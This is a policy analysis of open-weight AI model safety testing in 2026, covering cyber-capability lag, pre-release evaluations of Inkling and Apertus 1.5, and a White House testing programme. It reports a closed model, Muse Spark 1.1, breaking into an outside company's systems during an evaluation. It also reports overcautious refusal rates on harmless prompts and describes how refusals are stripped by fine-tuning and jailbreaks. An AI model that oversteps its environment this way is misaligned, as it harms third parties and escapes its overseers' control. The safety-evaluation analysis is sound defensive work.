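UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI tested an open model, found the closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones requiring a decade of experience. It also ran the models on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones. The closed models in the table are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

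| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | More than 7 months |

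The headline range for the lag describes the leading open model, GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the longer attack. Using the leading model is right for a warning, because an attacker can pick the best one available. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be somewhat shorter.

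The lag depends on what testers measure. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models across a mix of subjects. UK AISI warns against applying its own estimate of the lag to other abilities, such as biology.

The lag gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare. Once a closed model shows a new hacking ability, they have a few months to find and repair flaws, preferably with that model's help, before an open model may offer anyone a similar ability with no filters or account bans. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever measured. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. UK AISI does not make this forecast and cautions that its results cannot predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.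 Still, a hospital or water company that takes a year to replace old software shouldn't plan on having more than four to seven months.

### How the risk grows after the test

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software built around the model after release could take it further without any change to its weights.

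Attacks also become cheaper over time, as the removal of refusals did between 2023 and 2024. Running a model can be cheap too. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model doesn't get as far in each attempt, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

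Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an attack has two stages. Open model A succeeds at the first stage 80% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while open model B succeeds at the first 20% of the time and at the second 60% of the time. Used alone, A completes the attack 8% of the time and B 12%. An attacker who uses A for the first stage and B for the second succeeds 48% of the time. Testers who examined each model separately would have found nothing alarming in either, and B may not have existed when they tested A.

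A test before release should therefore account for improvements the developer can foresee, and outsiders should repeat it as tools change. Repeating it is easy with an open model because the weights remain available.

### What outsiders can do with public weights

CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it knew exactly which version it was testing. Its assessment of K3, done before the weights were public, was narrower. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the agencies to a selection of tests, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark.

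Outsiders testing a closed model depend on the developer for anything beyond ordinary customer access. CAISI and UK AISI measured the American models' full hacking ability on versions that the public cannot get, with the service-side safeguards switched off. Public weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, as UK AISI has done in some of its own research.

The weak refusals that worry CAISI can also help defenders directly. In July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse an attack on it by OpenAI models. Axios reports that American models' guardrails interfered, so the company used GLM-5.2.

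Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The British think tank argues that the UK should not follow if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI, because a ban would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees. It is arguing from British interests, much as CAISI does from American ones, but a ban would still raise those firms' costs.

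### What a finding can still change

A warning after release is most useful to people who haven't yet chosen a model or can change how they run it. A company that reads CAISI's hijacking results can keep an agent based on R1-0528 away from its email. A cloud provider can add filters to a model it hosts, and Concordia's results suggest that such filters restore much of the lost safety. Software makers can look for the kinds of flaws that K3 exploited.

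The developer can also improve the next version, as DeepSeek did between April and August. But people who downloaded the April weights can keep them, and anyone who wants weaker safeguards has a reason to choose the older copy.

The most useful change for the next model is to bring in outside testers earlier. Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro appeared 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model. In November 2026, Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, Stan reports. In December, DeepSeek adopted a policy that requires separate approval before it publishes a model's weights, and outside testers' findings could inform that decision.

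## Inkling and Apertus 1.5: two release tests from 2026

In July 2026, two very different developers let outsiders test their open-weight models before publishing them. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released Inkling on 15 July. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July (CSCS, 2026). Both developers also tested copies of their models with the refusals removed, so their results give some evidence of what an attacker could get from the weights.

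Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and sound. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines is focusing on letting customers adapt its models rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its developers publish the training data, code and methods as well as the weights.

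### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) explains the two questions behind the company's release decisions. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the ecosystem is ready, for example whether organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress. On this view, a model that is too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough later if defences improve, even if the model itself doesn't change.

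The question about the ecosystem hardly affected the decision on Inkling. The company knew that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It did not think scoring no higher than rival models on dangerous abilities was enough, so it also considered whether image and audio input, easy customisation or wider accessibility would make a harmful ability easier to use.

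The internal tests had three tracks:

- The track on weapons and hacking measured what the model knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about cyberattacks, and whether it could put that knowledge to use in realistic settings.
- The misuse track covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful behaviour when the model works as an agent with tools.
- The content track paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

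On every track, the company found Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in line with other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI, a data and testing company, looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

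The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do, using a framework it credits to OpenAI's gpt-oss work. It concluded from all these tests that publishing the weights would probably not increase the risk by much, given the open models people could already download.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company used "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do in weapons and hacking without its safeguards. The card gives no scores for these variants and does not describe the assumed attacker. It puts Inkling materially below the most capable public models on loss of control. It acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or worded indirectly, and advises companies to add their own filters. This advice is sensible for a company running a chatbot, but an attacker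 will ignore it. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than the ones American labs usually publish.

### What the published scores support

The card does include scores for the model as shipped. StrongREJECT contains openly harmful requests. FORTRESS contains harmful requests written to get past refusals, along with harmless ones that resemble them. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

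| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8 | 65.6 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 98.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |

Inkling resists disguised requests better than the Chinese models in the table and seldom refuses harmless ones, whereas Claude Fable 5 refuses nearly half of them. The StrongREJECT column is almost useless, because DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same score as Inkling even though FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's refusals at least 98% of the time.

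For a downloadable model, evidence about ability matters more. GLM-5.2, published a month earlier, scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while Inkling scored 63.8%. An attacker looking for an open model to help with hacking would probably have preferred GLM-5.2 to Inkling, though general computing skill is only a rough guide to hacking skill.

How easily people can run the models is a better reason for concern, especially with the smaller one. Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 chips in compressed form. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a compressed version of the smaller model that runs on one. The card gives Inkling-Small a score of 40 on a general index of ability, one point below Inkling, but it gives the same score to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of about the same size. So these figures also support the company's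 conclusion that Inkling and Inkling-Small add little to what people can already download.

Neither card gives a score for biology or for either model's ability to carry out an attack, the areas where a mistake would matter most. Readers get only the company's conclusion, which rests entirely on comparison with other models, whereas OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against a fixed danger threshold. A comparison alone does not prevent risk from building up over successive releases.

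### The case for staged release

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps. A developer might first let a limited group use a hosted version, then open it to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights only after that. Thinking Machines adds an intermediate step in which customers fine-tune the model with their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this step.

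Hosted fine-tuning lets a malicious customer do more than prompts alone would. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed this by using fine-tuning to remove the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. Protection at this stage therefore comes mostly from the host, which can monitor customers and cut them off.

Each step is supposed to strengthen defences before the next one:

- Trusted organisations get early use of the model to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing.
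- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities.
- Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which is how researchers learned that refusals are so easy to remove.
- The public can use the model under monitoring, so that the developer sees how people try to misuse it before the controls come off.

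Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that widening access also admits more people who might misuse the model. It therefore plans to admit the most trusted users first and widen access only when the evidence supports it, while moving fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. This gives defenders a head start, though it does little for organisations that are slow to repair their systems. Letting researchers examine the model's internals also risks leaking the weights unless they stay on the developer's servers.

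Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights the same day it opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, but held back Inkling-Small's weights for another 15 days while it finished testing. Inkling 2 Small is a clearer example of a staged release. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced the 594-billion-parameter model on 5 November. The company first offered it only on Tinker and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming were complete. By 1 December Amazon was listing it among open-weight models.

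A week of monitored use is a short time to learn how people misuse the model or to let defenders prepare. Before the outside tests had finished, the company also announced the week in which it would publish the weights. It could still have held them back after a bad result, but only by breaking a public timetable.

The essay states that it is a framework, not a release standard. It leaves open what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how much uncertainty should count, what should stop the process, and how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. The company plans to publish criteria and stop conditions. These matter most, because without them an outsider cannot tell whether the company is making a careful decision at each stage or just launching a product in stages.

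### How the Swiss project tested Apertus

In the Apertus 1.5 technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) assume that anyone can train away an open model's refusals, so they assess what the model could do without those refusals. A good average is enough on ordinary benchmarks, but in their security tests a single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release.

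The team tests every release candidate by hand before publication. Its safety and security lead then recommends for or against release, and this recommendation and the full test report inform the decision. For uses that assume a malicious user, such as weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse, testers examine both the original candidate and a version with its safeguards removed. With the original, they spend several conversations playing a malicious user who pretends to have an innocent interest.

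The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has a different alphabet and less training data but a notable number of speakers in Switzerland. Testing in Serbian revealed problems that an English-only test would have missed. The models refused fewer weapons requests in Serbian, and did not reliably correct harmful health advice or reject a false claim that a real person had been sued.

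Three Swiss organisations had early access to the candidates. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland assessed how useful they were for hacking. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the federal defence department, assessed overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, assessed how useful they were for weapons. Xu and colleagues also gave external evaluators the versions with safeguards removed.

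### What the Swiss tests found

Copies of the models with their refusals removed wrote realistic-looking instructions for weapons. None of the instructions the team examined was enough for someone to make a weapon at home, and none added anything to what is already on the web. The copies also gave no useful military information in the cases tested.

Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for cyberattacks and much less useful than other common open models. They also too often failed to produce output in the exact format that automated attack software needs. On child sexual abuse, the team used test cases based on published decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court. Versions with their safeguards removed were no more compliant than similarly modified copies of other models that anyone can already download. The team considered none of these findings serious enough to block the release.

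The models' refusals are weak against jailbreaks. The 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test, but with 31.5% when the requests used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability, not their training to refuse.

That training made the models less useful to ordinary users. On a set of difficult requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless, it raised the 8B model's refusal rate from 3.6% to 81.5%. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, so the rate of needless refusals is below 81.5%. The project also publishes the earlier version, from before most of this training, so an attacker doesn't need to remove the refusals. Publishing it is consistent with the project's reasoning, which justified the release only if the models were harmless without refusals.

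### Attackers, testers and decision-makers

The table compares the two assessments.

| | Inkling | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who fine-tunes the model to get the worst it can do | For weapons, a moderately sophisticated person working at home |
| Modified copies | Fine-tuned and refusal-suppressed | Refusals removed |
| Outside testers | Two commercial firms and two AI safety organisations | One security company and two federal bodies |
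| Reason for release | No material risk beyond existing open models | No finding serious enough to block release |
| Decision | The company | The project, informed by its safety lead's recommendation |

The Swiss project assumed a much weaker attacker than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Removing refusals exposes capabilities a model already has but does not add new ones. Xu and colleagues describe no attempt to make the models better at harmful tasks through further training, which limits what can be concluded from Orange's result. Fine-tuning can teach skills such as producing output in a fixed format, and a 70B model costs far less to train than Inkling.

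Because the team assumed a home attacker, it also left biological and nuclear weapons out of its own manual tests. It reasoned that both require specialised equipment or materials, and that such tests matter mainly for the most capable models. Spiez Laboratory's remit includes biological weapons, but the appendix on these tests gives Orange's findings, not the laboratory's. The best published evidence on biology is therefore indirect. On the WMDP questions, which also cover chemistry and cybersecurity, the larger Apertus scored 56.7%, about the same as Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B at 57.1%. This makes it unlikely that Apertus gave attackers much they did not already have.

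Neither set of testers was entirely detached. Thinking Machines had a product to launch. The Swiss federal bodies had nothing to sell, but ETH Zurich and EPFL are also federal institutions, and CSCS presents Apertus as a step towards "sovereign AI infrastructure" for the country, so a federal laboratory that reported a serious problem would have been criticising a national project. Still, Spiez Laboratory has expertise in weapons that few AI companies could match, and Thinking Machines names no government body among its testers.

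Xu and colleagues publish more of their findings than Thinking Machines does in its model cards, including the unflattering ones. They withhold the criteria for the manual tests, which could help malicious readers, but offer the full review on request. They also report that they ran out of time to test for unhealthy relationships between people and chatbots, and that they left out their manual tests on suicide and self-harm because they weren't sure the tests were valid. Handshake AI covered suicide and self-harm for Inkling, and each project tested something the other did not.

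In both cases the outside testers advised and the developer decided. Orange reported to the Apertus team, which judged whether the results were serious enough to block release. Thinking Machines drew its own conclusion from its testers' work.

The EU's duty to test for severe risks probably covered Inkling but not Apertus, because its threshold is 10^25 operations of training compute. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, comes to roughly 7 × 10^24. The Swiss team behind Apertus seems to have done most of its testing without any legal duty.

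### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in stages. It opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral released the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

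The company kept training the model during those three weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%, and its cybersecurity skills improved too. Anyone who tested the preview at the start therefore tested a weaker model than the one people can now download. A staged release provides evidence about the published weights only if the developer repeats the important tests on the final version.

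Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. The figure is an average over the hacking prompts in three public tests, including StrongREJECT, and applies to the model as shipped. The accompanying chart has no result for a copy without the guardrails, though Mistral may have tested such copies privately.

The missing result matters because Mistral promotes the model's security skills. Large 4 scored 51% on an index that measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws. Defenders need all three skills, and attackers need the first two. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 57% in Mistral's chart, so the company could have argued that Large 4 added little risk in this area. The security firms Mistral quotes, such as Booz Allen, mostly vouch for the model's usefulness to defenders.

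European regulators may know more. Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which at top speed could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in that time. Even a fifth of that would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the model did reach it, Mistral, which has signed the EU's Code of Practice, would owe the AI Office a full risk report that the public does not automatically see.

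### Amazon Ergo

Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters. In its launch post, Amazon (2026) compares Ergo with twelve other models on twelve benchmarks of coding, science and professional work. Ergo scores highest among American open models on all seven coding tests and beats Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 on one of them. None of the twelve benchmarks measures refusals, dangerous knowledge or the effect of removing safeguards.

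Here too, the lack of disclosure does not show that Amazon skipped the tests. The company's Frontier Model Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before release, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon has also published such assessments before. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) covers one of its earlier models. If Amazon followed its policy, it has similar results for Ergo, but they are a poor guide to misuse by attackers unless Amazon also tested modified copies.

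## The 2026 White House testing programme: whether to include open models

Thinking Machines, the Swiss universities and Mistral decided for themselves whether to bring in outside testers. In June 2026 the US government began setting up a programme in which developers let federal agencies test their most capable models before release. In early August officials told companies that the programme would leave out American open-weight models. Nine days later the White House was reportedly preparing to include the strongest of them.

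### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected on 21 May, hours before the planned signing. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the programme. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, they had to develop classified benchmarks for the hacking abilities of AI models, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release models.

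The director of the NSA determines which models cross the threshold. A developer can then give the government access to one of these models for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the first outside users. The order creates no power to block a release. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, preclearance or permits for AI models.

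The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what they had written (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people familiar with those meetings.

### Who submits, and why refusing is hard

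The framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It does not clearly define the last two criteria. The Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that scores on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks determine which models qualify. Under that rule, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to submit models, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

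Officials asked companies for versions as close to release as possible, which is sensible because a model can get better at hacking during a preview, as Mistral's Large 4 did. But the benchmarks in the order cover only hacking, so a model could pass them without anyone in government checking how much it helps with biological weapons, the other main worry about open weights.

No law obliges a company to take part, but executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns arose afterwards. OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework. A source told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the framework "voluntary in name only" in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open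 Weight Models* (2026). He argues that any company that does not cooperate faces the threat of export controls or some other intervention.

Critics who want less regulation object to the same pressure. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The order's disclaimer settles the legal question, but a large company with government contracts and chips to export may have little choice in practice.

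### The exemption and its reported reversal

News of the exemption came out on the day of the meeting. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions. Axios added that the framework explicitly rules out interpreting any part of it as a restriction on open models after their release. The exemption concerned early access and did not stop the government from testing published weights, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier.

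The exemption was provisional from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the next day that officials at the same meeting had said that adding open models was under consideration. On 13 August WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to add them. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), a summary of the WIRED story, reports that the programme could include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

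According to CBS News, the framework was still secret on 10 September. It is unclear what happened to the plan between then and December, whether the administration adopted the change, whether any developer has submitted an open model, and what "frontier-level" would mean for such a model.

The definition of "frontier-level" could decide whether the change has any effect. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months. If the term means matching the best closed model of the day, hardly any open model will qualify, and the rest will be released untested with abilities that would have triggered a review when a closed model first had them. A fixed threshold would avoid this. Once the NSA had judged a level of hacking ability serious enough to examine, an open model that reached it half a year later would get the same examination, when the result mattered more.

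The secrecy makes this hard to check. The White House cites national security and says the document is still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That seems right, because publishing the test questions could help a developer train its model to pass, while publishing the programme's scope would only tell developers whether they were in it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

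### The campaign for open weights

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights spread AI through the economy, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders models comparable to those attackers use. The following week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries.

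The signatories had commercial interests at stake. Nvidia develops open models and sells the chips that run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. That is debatable for Meta, which had opened its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 to developers two weeks earlier.

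The letter is a weak argument for skipping government tests, because the signatories did not ask for that. They wrote it days after reports that the administration might ban Chinese models, and they opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions". They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, and they supported rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. MacCarthy, who also opposes a ban on open models, thinks the campaign to prevent one "overshot its mark" by ending with an exemption from safety review.

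### Testing a model whose safeguards come off

Users can remove an open model's safeguards in minutes, as every experiment since Llama 2 has confirmed, and attackers will use the altered copy. But removing a model's refusals does not remove its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which the government's benchmarks are meant to measure. The common argument that open models should be exempt because their safeguards can be removed therefore applies only to tests of refusals.

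A capability test matters more when a model's safeguards can be removed. If the NSA finds that a hosted model is dangerously good at hacking, the company can still restrict access to it. The publisher of an open model can't do that after release, so the decision to release depends almost entirely on what the model can do without its refusals. The government should ask for a copy with the refusals removed and try to make it more capable by fine-tuning, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

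MacCarthy answers the argument differently, by pointing out that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This comparison understates the extra risk from open models, because a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the data and cut off a customer, and a distilled model is a different and usually weaker one. MacCarthy also cites a researcher who asked an open Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. This shows that the model complied, but a capability test is needed to establish whether the answer would have worked.

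Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes a better version of the objection in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that people will fine-tune an open model, connect it to tools and make thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still give users a misleading impression of government approval.

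Oktenli is right that a passing model's score is only a lower bound on what later versions can do, and that a government seal would suggest more. But a dangerous result does not go out of date in the same way. If the original model can already break into company networks, later modifications cannot remove that ability from the copies attackers have kept. The sensible response is to report a pass as a result for the tested version only, and to repeat the test as tools improve.

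Oktenli would instead concentrate government testing on high-risk systems in use, including their tools, permissions and network access. A bank or power company running an AI agent should test it that way. But attackers will not submit their systems for testing, so this cannot replace examining the weights. Oktenli also wants open-weight developers to publish capability evaluations that others can reproduce, which would supply much of the information government reviewers would look for.

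### The cost to smaller developers

Oktenli's other main argument is that large companies can afford months of legal and compliance costs that small ones cannot, and that China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release.

The framework as reported would cause a shorter delay than that. The review would apply only to state-of-the-art models and last up to 30 days, not much longer than the roughly three weeks for which Mistral previewed Large 4. The security requirements might be harder on a small laboratory. During the review, models would have to stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees, apparently including the developer's own, would have limited access.

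Exemption could also hurt the companies it is meant to help. Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". PYMNTS makes a similar point about banks and payment firms, which would find it harder to justify using an untested model. Letting open-weight developers volunteer for the review would reduce this disadvantage with few drawbacks.

Anthropic has proposed testing models above a capability threshold and exempting smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but does not want AI companies to set the thresholds alone. For open weights, exempting developers by size is a mistake. A small company can train a dangerous model by starting from someone else's weights, and the company's revenue does not affect how much harm an attacker can do with that model. The capability threshold already spares most small developers.

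### Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2

MacCarthy's main example involves Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that Meta made available through an interface on 9 July. On 5 August Meta disclosed that the model had attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The testing firm Irregular had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. The model found a vulnerability in an outside service, broke in and made unauthorised changes.

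Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy considers it absurd that this plan should excuse 1.2 from the testing that 1.1 would need. The example doesn't fit the White House programme perfectly, because Muse Spark 1.1 came out before the framework existed and the Journal's sources thought Meta's models might fall below the threshold anyway. The exemption also applied only to the government's review, so Meta could still run its own tests.

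The underlying argument is sound, because the same test result is more useful before an open release. The table shows how Meta could respond to two possible findings.

| Finding | Hosted 1.1 | 1.2, before publishing the weights | 1.2, after publishing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees to hacking requests too readily | Retrain it or add filters | Retrain it, though users can undo this | Publish a corrected version, which attackers can ignore |
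| Without refusals, it can break into real companies | Restrict access and monitor accounts | Withhold the weights | Warn defenders |

Meta's disclosure about 1.1 came 27 days after the launch. That was late, but Meta could still restrict the model because it was hosted. If Meta had discovered a comparable ability 27 days after publishing the weights of 1.2, it could only have warned people. A government review in the month before publication would have come while Meta could still withhold the weights.

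Meta published the weights of version 1.2 in October, as Muse Spark Open, after testing the model against Meta's own thresholds. It is unclear whether any government agency examined it before release. An outside review would have been most useful here, since Meta set the thresholds, ran the tests and wanted to release the model.

### What could follow a failed test

If an American open model did badly in the government's tests, the order would not stop its developer from publishing the weights. The developer would have to weigh the NSA's warning against its plans, knowing that it would look reckless if someone later used the model in an attack. That might be enough to deter a company such as Meta. The review would also give the government up to 30 days to warn software makers about the kinds of flaws the model can exploit, which is useful even if the release goes ahead.

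A binding rule would need an act of Congress. MacCarthy wants legislators to make the reviews mandatory and to ban models that fail. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, but it is unclear how the bill would treat open weights.

A ban would work best before publication, when only one company holds the weights. MacCarthy thinks it could also work afterwards, because attackers would have to download the model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. MacCarthy underestimates how easily files spread, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed. Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so an attacker may not need a hosting site or a cloud company.

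MacCarthy compares such a ban with gun control and copyright law, which reduce harm even though some people break them. The comparison is fair for casual misuse, because ordinary companies would drop a banned model and fewer people would come across it. But a single capable group could cause the worst outcomes, and it would have strong reason to keep a copy. Copyright law also gives the argument only limited support, since pirated files are still easy to find.

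Foreign models are even harder for the framework to cover. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government can test the published weights without help from their developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, but a bad result would come too late to prevent release. The government could then restrict what Americans do with the models. The administration has considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. It has also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which often requires American firms to get a licence before supplying them, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). In a letter, Senator Cotton's office proposed barring government contractors from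 using Chinese models, a ban that would not depend on any test.

None of these measures would retrieve a copy from an attacker. They would mainly affect law-abiding users, including researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

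Testing American open models is futile only if a Chinese model of equal ability is already available, since attackers could then use that one instead. If an American model would be the most capable one that anybody can download, publishing it adds to the risk. The government cannot tell which situation it is in without testing both the American and the Chinese models. The 2024 debate over marginal risk centred on this comparison.

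Testing American models could also help in negotiations with China. MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of access to the US market for every model, foreign or domestic, and thinks the exemption gives away that leverage. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that a joint agreement is more likely if both countries develop frontier open models, because each would then be accepting limits on its own models. If the United States had no such models, China could dismiss an American proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. China could make much the same objection if Washington proposed testing open models but did not test American ones.

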